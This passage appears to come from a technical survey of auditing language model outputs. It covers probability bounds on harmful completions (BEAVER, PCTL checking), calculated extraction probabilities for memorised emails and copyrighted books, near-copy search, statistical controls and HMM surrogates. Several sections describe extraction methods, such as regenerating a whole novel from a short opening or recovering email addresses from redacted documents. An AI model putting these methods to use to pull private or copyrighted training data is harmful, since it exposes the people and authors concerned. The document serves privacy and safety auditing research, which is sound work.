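| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.85 |

On the third pass, BEAVER picks "Call us", which has probability 0.30, over "The", which has 0.25. It picks the more probable prefix because resolving a prefix can narrow the interval by at most that prefix's probability.

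Another version of the paper proves that BEAVER's rule resolves every prefix with a probability above a given tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. This doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, because 10,000 unfinished prefixes with a probability of 0.00005 each would still leave half of the total probability unresolved. Choosing prefixes at random, in proportion to their probability, worked nearly as well. On a set of mathematics problems, the average gap for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.019 with BEAVER's rule and 0.032 with random choice.

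### What 100 forward passes can certify

Wadhwa and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on four tasks. The email task tests for real addresses from the Enron email corpus. The code task tests for known insecure patterns in completions of Rust programs. The other two use classifiers to detect toxic language and agreement with stereotypes. Each prompt gets at most 100 forward passes, and a run stops early if the gap falls below 0.01. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the lower bound on the probability of a violation is above 10%.

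The table compares BEAVER with a sampling baseline that had about 1,000 forward passes per prompt, ten times as many as BEAVER. It shows the share of prompts that each method certified as risky, averaged across six of the models.

| Task | Prompts | Horizon in tokens | BEAVER | Sampling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 100 | 16 | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Insecure code | 204 | 32 | 25.0% | 8.8% |
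| Agreement with stereotypes | 320 | 48 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxic language | 318 | 32 | 10.3% | 4.0% |

BEAVER certified almost three times as many insecure-code prompts as the baseline but had no advantage on emails. Wadhwa and colleagues explain that the email responses are so short that sampling covers most of the likely ones. The prompts for the other three tasks include instructions to behave badly, so the percentages don't describe everyday use.

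Many runs used up their budget without reaching the target gap. On insecure code, nine of the 12 models averaged more than 90 passes per prompt. The tree is deep compared with the budget. Following one response to its 32nd token takes 32 passes, and the safe total can't grow until a response ends. Pruning also contributes, because a run with a pruned mass above 0.01 can't reach the target gap however many passes it gets, and the pruned mass on insecure code averaged 0.081.

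A low percentage of prompts certified as risky therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. Microsoft's Phi-4 had no prompts certified as risky for stereotypes or toxic language, but it used 99 passes per prompt on average, so most of these prompts were probably undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues give the same warning about Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like one of the safest models in their results. The other version of the paper sorts prompts into risky, safe and open, which separates the undecided prompts from the safe ones.

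Treating every violation as permanent also changes what the toxicity result means. Once a telephone number appears in a text, it stays there, but a classifier may give a sentence a high toxicity score halfway through and a low one at the end. BEAVER counts such a response as toxic. The other version avoids this by checking only complete responses, so it must follow each branch to its end.

Two of the paper's figures for Qwen3-4B at temperature 1 are hard to reconcile. BEAVER certified 43.6% of the insecure-code prompts in one experiment and 33.3% in another. In the second experiment, lowering the temperature to 0.33 raised the share to 53.9%. Part of that increase may come from tighter bounds, because a lower temperature puts more probability on fewer responses. But lowering the temperature also changes how often the model writes insecure code, and the share alone doesn't separate the two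 effects.

At the same budget of 100 passes, BEAVER's average interval for Qwen3-4B on the mathematics problems was about seven times narrower than the sampling baseline's. This fits the conference abstract, in which Wadhwa and colleagues report bounds six to eight times tighter. BEAVER's bounds can also help to compare models. The average probability of a correct answer was between 0.435 and 0.454 for Llama 3.3 70B, between 0.404 and 0.426 for Qwen3-30B, and between 0.395 and 0.439 for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama is therefore certainly better than Qwen3-30B, but Qwen2.5-14B could be better or worse than Qwen3-30B, and even slightly better than Llama. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that these three larger models have a clear order, which the intervals only partly support.

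### A comparison with ordinary sampling

The sampling baseline draws complete responses, keeps one copy of each and adds up their exact probabilities, instead of counting matches as is usual. Any response it hasn't drawn counts as unresolved. To certify a prompt as risky, it has to find distinct violating responses whose probabilities add up to more than 0.1.

This severely handicaps the baseline when a model can phrase the same violation in many ways. A budget of 1,000 forward passes allows about 31 responses of 32 tokens. If every response to a prompt is insecure but none has a probability above 0.001, the baseline's total is at most 0.031, so it can't certify the prompt. An auditor who counted violations would find 31 in 31 responses, which gives a lower limit of 0.91 on the probability of a violation, with 95% confidence.

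BEAVER also benefits from counting whole prefixes. If insecure code appears by the tenth token, BEAVER adds the probability of those ten tokens, which covers every way the response could continue. The baseline adds only the probability of the one continuation it drew. The difference should be small for emails, where the response usually ends right after the address. This may be another reason the two methods tied on that task.

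A fairer comparison would use an ordinary binomial confidence interval. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is above 10%, an auditor needs at least two violations in three responses, or seven in 31. Three responses of 32 tokens each take about 100 passes, as many as BEAVER used, and 31 responses take about 1,000. The table shows how often counting violations in this way would certify a prompt as risky.

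| True probability of a violation | 100 passes (3 responses) | 1,000 passes (31 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99.9% |

With 100 passes, counting is a poor method. Even three safe responses out of three would show only that the probability of a violation is below 0.63. BEAVER can do much better with the same 100 passes if a few likely prefixes contain most of the violations.

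With 1,000 passes, counting would detect most prompts with a violation probability of 0.3 or more, no matter how many forms the violation takes. The gap between 25.0% and 8.8% therefore probably overstates BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling at that budget, by an amount that depends on the unknown true probabilities. Sampling also runs well in parallel, since a graphics processor can generate all 31 responses at once, while BEAVER needs the result of one pass before it can choose the next prefix.

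BEAVER's certificates still have the advantage of certainty. With 31 responses, counting would wrongly certify a prompt just below the 10% threshold about 3% of the time. If all 204 insecure-code prompts were just below the threshold, counting would produce about six false alarms.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

BEAVER can use its passes anywhere in the tree. A simpler approach, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), applies the same cut-off rule after every prefix. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, α, or until there are k of them. The paper's tool, LLMChecker, sends the remaining probability at each step to a dead end and repeats the process up to a fixed horizon. It then gives the tree to Storm, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in random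 processes. Auditors write their questions in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the text eventually contains a gendered word with probability below 0.01".

Storm computes the exact probability for the tree, but this is only a lower bound for the language model because outputs left out of the tree may also contain matches. If every step keeps at least a share α of the probability, L steps keep at least αᴸ of the total.

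| Share kept at each step | Guaranteed after 5 tokens | Guaranteed after 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% |

Keeping 90% of the probability at each step guarantees only 3.4% of the total for a 32-token response. Even that guarantee fails if the limit of k tokens is reached before the kept tokens make up the share α.

The experiments therefore use short horizons of 2 to 10 tokens. In one, Gross and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models the opening words of *Lolita* and calculated the probability that the next five tokens would closely match the book. They got 0.33 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for the 2-billion-parameter one. At each step they kept 90% of the probability or five tokens, which at best guarantees that the tree covers 59% of the total probability. The smaller model's true probability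 could be as high as 0.47, so these figures alone don't prove that the larger model is more likely to reproduce the text.

They also found that Mistral 7B continued "The player won because" with male terms with probability 0.0365 and with female terms with probability 0.0030. They kept 80% of the probability or 15 tokens at each of five steps, so the guaranteed coverage is at most 33%, and the unexplored part could reverse this result too. The tree for the male terms had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and another seven to check. Most of the checking time was avoidable because every text has its own branch in the tree, so the answer is the sum of the matching branches' probabilities.

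Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *REFUSAL IS NOT ROBUSTNESS*, used the same cut-off, which they called bounded continuation analysis, on four models that refused each of 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. The total probability of harmful continuations in the trees still ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B.

An upper bound that includes the discarded probability is sound but can be too high to be useful. Cooper and colleagues had this problem when they used beam search to look for near-copies of training text, because the branches they dropped could hold a lot of probability.

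The auditor could use the hybrid method to estimate the part that the search left unexplored. In the worked example, after two passes, BEAVER had found violations with a total probability of 0.22 and left 0.63 unresolved. The auditor could draw responses only from the unresolved part, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If a share s of them contained the number, the estimate would be 0.22 + 0.63 × s. With 100 such responses, the standard error would be at most 0.032, or at most 0.0015 if the search had left only 0.03 unresolved. The sound bounds from the search would still hold. For a response of several hundred tokens, however, 100 forward passes are too few to reach the end of even one branch. Unless violations tend to come early, nearly all the probability is still unresolved, and the hybrid method is little better than ordinary sampling.

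## What have calculated probabilities shown about memorised text?

An auditor can check whether a model has memorised a particular text by calculating the text's probability in one forward pass. There is no need to search the tree of possible outputs, because the text is a single path through it. The calculation takes little enough compute to do for whole books.

The auditor splits a passage from the training data into a prompt and an ending, each usually 50 tokens long. The extraction probability, p_z, is the probability that the model continues the prompt with exactly that ending. It doesn't include the probability that the model then stops, since the auditor looks only at the next 50 tokens.

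### How many attempts it takes

As with any pattern, n independent attempts all miss the ending with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. For the chance of at least one exact copy to reach p, this must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

With top-k decoding and k = 40, the *Gatsby* passage that greedy decoding never reproduces has p_z = 0.1431, which gives the following numbers.

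| Chance of at least one exact copy | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 30 |
| 99.9% | 45 |

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure and the formula. Until then, the usual test was to let the model continue the passage by greedy decoding and check for an exact match. This test can miss a memorised passage. In one of the paper's examples, Pythia 12B, an open model, ranked the correct token second at the 37th step of an ending and first at every other step. Greedy decoding took the wrong token at the 37th step and never returned to the original text. With top-k decoding, the model writes the whole ending with probability 0.162.

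They also checked the formula by drawing 1,000 continuations from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The results matched the calculated values.

The main experiments used 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which is part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the endings with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With top-k decoding and enough attempts, the shares rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The shares have a limit because top-k gives zero probability to any ending that contains a token outside the 40 most likely.

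With few attempts, sampling extracts fewer emails than greedy decoding. If an email counts as extractable only when the chance of an exact copy is at least 50%, Pythia 2.8B needs about 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate. If the chance must be 99.9%, it needs about 169. Both pairs of numbers correspond to a per-attempt extraction probability, p_z, of 0.04, which about 1.3% of the emails exceed. Any choice of n and p sets a threshold on p_z, so studies that choose them differently are still easy to compare.

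Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but under top-k decoding GPT-Neo reproduced a larger share of them at every number of attempts.

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from Meta for privacy audits that includes this calculation. They tried it on Pythia 12B with 10,000 Enron emails. Under top-k decoding, 6.8% of the endings had an extraction probability above 0.01, and 1.4% had one above 0.5. Under greedy decoding, the extraction rate was 4.5%, well above the 3.07% that Hayes and colleagues found for the same model and corpus. The gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Melis and colleagues note that the original description of the experiment leaves out some details of the email filtering. Even when the probability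 of each passage is exact, the percentages depend on which passages the auditor picks.

### Whole books

An average over many texts can hide one that the model has memorised almost completely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It found that only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, have a probability of at least 0.001 of being reproduced by Llama 3.1 70B. At the same threshold, the model has memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

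They placed a 100-token window at the start of each book, calculated the extraction probability of the window's second half, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. The project took 394 days of computing time on graphics processors. Sampling thousands of continuations for each window would have been impractical at this scale.

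They then measured coverage, the share of a book's text, counted in characters, that lies in at least one ending above a given probability. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the use of his books.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 0.01 | Coverage at 0.1 | Coverage at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
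| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Like *Sandman Slim*, most of the 200 books had low coverage, below 2% at a threshold of 0.001 even for the two Llama models in the table. Coverage of the same book also varied between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

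Coverage is a generous measure, because each character lies in about 20 overlapping endings and only one of them has to pass. It can also miss memorised text if the prompt is too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Each ending needs the 50 tokens before it as a prompt, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can get the book out of the model. But Cooper and colleagues got a near-perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B by giving it only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They let the model continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time, with its own earlier output as context. The copy's similarity to the book was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they helped it by replacing the end-of-sequence token with the next chapter's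 heading.

In their view, the results help both sides in the lawsuits over AI training. A model that has memorised most of a book may count as a copy of it under American law, which would expose its developer to large damages. But memorisation varies so much between books that authors may find it hard to sue as a single class.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) studied commercial chatbots through the text they generated instead of calculated probabilities. It recovered 95.8% of one book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

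### Near-copies

The extraction probability counts only outputs that match the original text exactly. If a model adds a space after a dash in *Gatsby*, the output no longer matches, although a reader would hardly notice. In their 2026 work on near-copies, Cooper and colleagues therefore count every 50-token ending within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

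The probability of a near-copy is the sum over all these endings, and there are far too many to score one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of endings with at most two replacements is

1 + 50 × 31,999 + 1,225 × 31,999² ≈ 1.25 × 10¹²,

where 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two positions out of 50. At 10,000 forward passes per second, scoring them would take four years for a single passage. Top-k decoding with k = 40 rules out most of them, because each replacement must be among the 40 likeliest tokens at its position. That leaves at most about two million endings with two replacements, but up to 2 × 10¹⁴ with five.

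Cooper and colleagues use beam search to find the most likely endings without going through them all. Their search keeps 20 partial endings. At each step, it runs the model on all 20 and extends each one with each of the 40 tokens that top-k decoding allows, which gives 800 candidates. It keeps the 20 most probable and moves on to the next token. After the last token, it keeps all 800.

Each of the 800 endings now has an exact probability under top-k decoding. The auditor discards the endings that are more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy. For the *Gatsby* passage with p_z = 0.1431, this bound is 0.716, so on average the model writes a near-copy in at least seven out of ten attempts.

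The search processes 20 partial endings for 50 steps, so it takes about as much computation as sampling 20 endings. For the *Gatsby* passage whose Monte Carlo estimate took thousands of samples to become steady, the search found 89.4% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. Twenty samples would have had roughly an 80% chance of containing no near-copy.

Beam search did much worse when Boyd and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, where it typically found only 18% of the probability. It works better here because memorised text leaves the model with little choice. For a 50-token ending to reach a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least

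0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87.

If a 50-token ending must have a probability of at least 0.001, it can contain three tokens with a probability of 0.1 only if the other 47 each have a probability of 1. Any token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most 1/2, and ten such tokens would bring the product below 0.001. The ending can therefore depart from the model's first choice at most nine times, so it is usually among the 20 most probable candidates at every step.

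A search that keeps the 20 most likely partial endings at each step will find every ending with a probability above 1/21, or about 0.048. The probabilities of the partial endings at any step add up to at most 1, so at most 20 of them can be above 1/21, and the search keeps them all. An ending's probability never rises as it gets longer, so one that finishes above 1/21 was above it at every earlier step. The search may lose less likely endings, and it can miss most of the total probability when that total comes from thousands of very unlikely near-copies.

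A refined version drops partial endings that can no longer finish within five edits of the original, so it can keep more of the others. It has to track several alignments with the original, because a later insertion or deletion can realign text that has shifted.

The next table shows the results for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. For top-k decoding, a passage counts if its probability is at least 0.001.

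| Decoding | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached a probability of 0.001 only when near-copies were counted. The total probability of a passage's near-copies averaged 0.086 and was at most 0.863. The passages overlap heavily, since the book has room for only about 700 separate 100-token passages, so these are not 1,606 independent findings. Llama 2 7B had only 76 such passages, so on this book a test for exact copies misses more in the larger model.

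The exact words had a probability of zero for 1,289 of the 1,606 passages. A zero means only that at least one token in the passage fell outside the top 40, so it depends on the decoding scheme.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) avoids this dependence on settings by using an upper limit based on the rank of each token. The r − 1 tokens ranked above the r-th are each at least as probable as it is, so its probability is at most 1/r. Temperature and top-k don't change the order of the tokens, so the product of 1/r over the passage is an upper limit on p_z at any temperature and any k. In the Pythia example above, one token ranked second and all the others first, so the limit is 1/2, compared with the actual value of 0.162 for k = 40. A developer can use such a limit without knowing which settings customers will choose.

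### Telling memory from prediction

A capable model can also reproduce a text it has never seen if the text is predictable enough. Researchers guard against this with negative controls, which are passages the model can't have memorised. Hayes and colleagues used spam emails from outside the training data. Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the ending within 500,000 attempts for 0.3% of the spam emails and 4.4% of the Enron emails. Spam differs from office email, though, so part of this gap could come from one being easier to predict than the other.

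In the book study, Cooper and colleagues used novels published after Llama 3.1's training, including *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which has about 62,000 windows. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of its passages had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵. They also tested Phi-4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

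*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* makes such controls a requirement rather than an informal check. Cooper and colleagues argue there that reproducing a training passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model is more likely to reproduce it than to reproduce comparable unseen text. In an extreme case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B Instruct does this equally well for training and unseen passages, so its success is not evidence of memorisation.

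Optimised prompts can be just as misleading. One published method looks for a prompt that is shorter than the target text but still makes the model write it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

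Their test starts with N unseen passages, which the auditor chooses in the same way as the passage in question and scores with the same prompts and settings. The p-value of the passage is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If the passage were unseen too, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so a p-value of 0.01 or less would occur at most 1% of the time. This guarantee applies to each passage separately, so an auditor who tested 5,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should still expect up to 50 false alarms.

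The test on OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its training cutoff. With greedy decoding, the results depended strongly on the length of the ending.

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token endings, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so a study without controls would overstate memorisation. The 50-token endings gave more evidence of memorisation than the 10-token endings, although the model reproduced fewer of them. At a threshold on the calculated probability with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold exceeded that rate by 2.64 percentage points for 50-token endings and 1.06 for 10-token endings.

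A telephone number is only a few tokens long, so the auditor needs controls to show that a model has memorised it. The auditor could, for example, score made-up numbers in the same format after the same prompt. If the man's number scores higher than each of 9,999 made-up numbers, its p-value is 0.0001.

It makes no difference to the man whether the model memorised his number or guessed it, which is why Liu, Evans and Xiong treat extraction as a separate risk from those that most privacy tests measure. For example, membership inference tests whether someone can tell that a text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that a good result on such a test doesn't limit how often the text appears in the output. A widely quoted text may be likely to appear even if one more copy in the training data makes hardly any difference. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) also reports that extraction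 and membership inference audits can give conflicting results for the same model.

When the question is about one particular book, there is no population of passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues instead used a newer book by the same author as a control. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed its quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and took the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold.

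For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which makes the earlier choice of 0.001 look extremely cautious. Passages above their book's threshold covered 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed. The thresholds have no known error rate, because each is the highest value found in one control book, and a different control could give a higher one.

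Many passages that pass the comparison with unseen text would never appear in practice. Even if a passage had a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe, at a thousand attempts per second, to have a 95% chance of producing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. For a 95% chance within 100,000 attempts, its probability must be at least 0.00003. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable as exact copies, and at least 18.7% if near-copies count.

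### Diffusion language models

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the extraction probability to diffusion language models. These models start with a text that is partly or entirely blank and fill in several positions at a time, in an order that can change from run to run, instead of writing from left to right.

For a given order, the model fills the blanks within each step independently, so the probability of recovering the original is the product of the token probabilities, each based on the tokens from earlier steps. The extraction probability is the average of this product over all possible orders. There are usually too many orders to go through, so Luo and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample. For 200 training passages, estimates from 1,024 random patterns of blanks agreed closely with the share of exact matches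 in 100,000 generated outputs.

The probability of recovering the original text depends on how many steps the model takes to fill in the missing tokens. Suppose two tokens are missing, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 while both are missing, but gives the second 0.9 once the first is in place. The model recovers the original with probability 0.25 if it fills both at once, and 0.45 if it fills the first and then the second. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order, filling in the tokens in finer steps never lowers this probability, provided that more correct context never makes a correct token less likely.

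They also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data and then on Enron emails. Each model got 3,000 prompts that led up to an email address. For 213 prompts, the autoregressive model had at least an even chance of writing the exact address within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion model had such a chance for 16 prompts when it filled in one token at a time, and for none when it filled in all the tokens at once.

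These prompts contain only the text before the address, although a diffusion model can also use the text after it. Wang and Asokan (2026) argue in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that such tests underestimate the risk. They gave two diffusion models 50 tokens from each 100-token passage. When the tokens came from both ends, the models exactly recovered up to three times as many passages as when all 50 came from the beginning.

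An attacker might also have a document with only the personal details redacted. Given such documents, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text with greedy decoding. But it did better than LLaDA when the attacker sampled several candidate addresses and used the text after the gap to choose between them. All these models were fine-tuned on the test data for five passes, so the percentages are probably much higher than for an address that appeared once in a model's original training data.

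## Can a simpler model stand in for the large one?

An auditor can train a tractable model to imitate the transformer and calculate pattern probabilities exactly for the imitation, instead of summing over the transformer's outputs. Most researchers use a hidden Markov model (HMM) and combine it with an automaton as before. Training takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and the auditor can then calculate probabilities for any number of patterns.

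### From keywords to any automaton

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states to imitate GPT-2 Large. They drew 200,000 new samples of 32 tokens for each of 40 rounds of training, and adjusted the HMM to make these samples as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the two models,

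D = the average of ln(P(y) / Q(y)) over outputs y of the language model,

where P(y) is the output's probability under the language model and Q(y) its probability under the HMM. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

The GeLaTo system makes GPT-2 write sentences that contain given keywords. At each step, it multiplies GPT-2's probability for each possible next token by the HMM's probability that the finished sentence will contain all the keywords, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. On a standard test with three to five keywords, every sentence contained all of them. The sentences also improved as the HMM imitated GPT-2 more closely.

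GeLaTo's algorithm works only for keywords. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extended the approach to any deterministic automaton with a system called Ctrl-G, which calculates backwards from the end of the output. Let rₜ(z, s) be the probability that the automaton finishes in an accepting state, given that after t tokens the HMM is in hidden state z and the automaton in state s. After the last token, this is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. For earlier positions,

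rₜ(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(y | z′) × rₜ₊₁(z′, δ(s, y)), summed over every hidden state z′ and token y.

Ctrl-G treats all the tokens that take the automaton from one state to another as a single edge. For n tokens, m edges and h hidden states, the calculation takes O(nmh²) time, so doubling the number of hidden states quadruples the time.

Suppose an HMM has one hidden state for prose and one for contact details. Prose continues with probability 0.9 and contact details with probability 0.5. The private number is a single token, which has probability 0.2 in the contact state and 0 in the prose state. The probability that the next token is the number is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from prose and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from contact details. For the next two tokens together, the probabilities are

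from prose: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.046,

from contact details: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.15.

The prompt affects the answer only through the probabilities of the two starting states. If the HMM is in the contact state with probability 0.3 when the prompt ends, the pattern probability is 0.7 × 0.046 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.077. The auditor can calculate the pattern probability for each starting state once and reuse both values for every prompt.

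The Ctrl-G team trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states on five million samples to imitate TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The HMM has about 2 billion parameters, more than a quarter as many as TULU2. The nine-state automaton for telephone numbers has at most 81 edges. With that automaton, computing the probability over a horizon of 50 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹² multiplications, about as many as TULU2 needs to write 12 responses of that length.

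### Making the imitation respond to the prompt

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard HMM's predictions hardly depend on the content of the prompt. The paper compares predictions for the next word after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". An HMM that imitated GPT-2 Large gave almost the same distribution for both, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely after the first prompt.

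Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) takes the probabilities of the HMM's starting hidden states from the language model. A small trained layer computes them from the language model's internal representation of the text so far. In the example above, they would replace the 0.7 and 0.3. The HMM still does the rest of the calculation, so the backward values can still be reused. LTLA lowered the perplexity of continuations by about 10 to 15% and that of the next token by 60%.

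The number of hidden states still limits how much information about the prompt an HMM can carry forward. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the text so far and its continuation can share at most log₂ h bits of information, where h is the number of hidden states. That is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768. A model needs about 23 bits to repeat any one of ten million equally likely telephone numbers from its prompt. An HMM would therefore need about ten million hidden states, and its transition matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries. A transformer can copy the number, so an HMM can greatly underestimate how often a chatbot repeats private data from a document in its prompt.

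### More complicated patterns

Two papers from 2026 extend the calculation to patterns that are impractical for deterministic automata. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) uses pushdown automata, which have a stack to track open brackets and other nested structures. Its method, PASTA-G, splits the output where each bracket closes.

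Suppose a source writes four brackets, each independently "(" or ")" with equal probability. If the second bracket closes the first, the last two must also balance, as in "()()", which has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If the fourth closes the first, the two in between must balance, as in "(())", which also has probability 1/16. The probability that the string balances is therefore 1/8, which matches the count of two balanced strings out of 16.

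The time for this calculation grows polynomially with the length of the output. An equivalent finite automaton grows exponentially when there are two or more kinds of bracket, because its states must record the order in which the brackets opened. With one kind, its states only need to record the number of open brackets, so about n/2 states are enough for outputs of length n. Scribner and colleagues found exponential growth in their test on one kind of bracket because they built the automaton by listing possible contents of the stack.

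PASTA-G's results matched complete enumeration, but only for random HMMs with two hidden states and outputs of up to ten symbols. Its stored table grows with the square of the number of hidden states. With 32,768 states and 50 tokens, the table would hold more than 50 billion numbers even for the simplest pushdown automaton. Scribner and colleagues also have not yet solved the problem of language-model tokens that do not line up with a grammar's symbols.

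*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* deals with nondeterministic automata. One of its test patterns requires at least one word from a list to appear exactly once. A deterministic automaton has to record whether each word has appeared zero times, once, or more than once, so a list of 20 words takes about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, states. A nondeterministic automaton can have a separate branch for each word that tracks only that word, so it needs only a few states per word.

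The paper's method, NFA-LM, avoids counting a string several times by putting the automaton's states in a fixed order and counting each continuation only through the first state that can accept it. It estimates the sums from stored samples. With a limit of 256 seconds per task, NFA-LM produced valid text for all 500 test patterns, in about 28 seconds on average. Ctrl-G, which needs a deterministic automaton, did so for fewer than half.

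### Errors that matter in an audit but not in steering

All these systems steer a language model towards text that satisfies a constraint. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses the same calculation to keep answers in a required format. In *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck extend it from strict rules to qualities such as toxicity. They give each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights to score a whole text. They can then use the HMM to calculate the exact expected score over all continuations.

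Steering works even when the HMM's probabilities are poor. Ctrl-G gives probability zero to any token after which the constraint can no longer hold, so a finished output always satisfies it. Suppose the private number will appear with probability 0.01 after one token and 0.02 after another, but the HMM's estimates are 0.10 and 0.20. Rescaling the token probabilities to sum to one cancels the factor of ten, so the steered text still has exactly the right distribution. But an auditor who reported the HMM's probability would overstate the risk tenfold.

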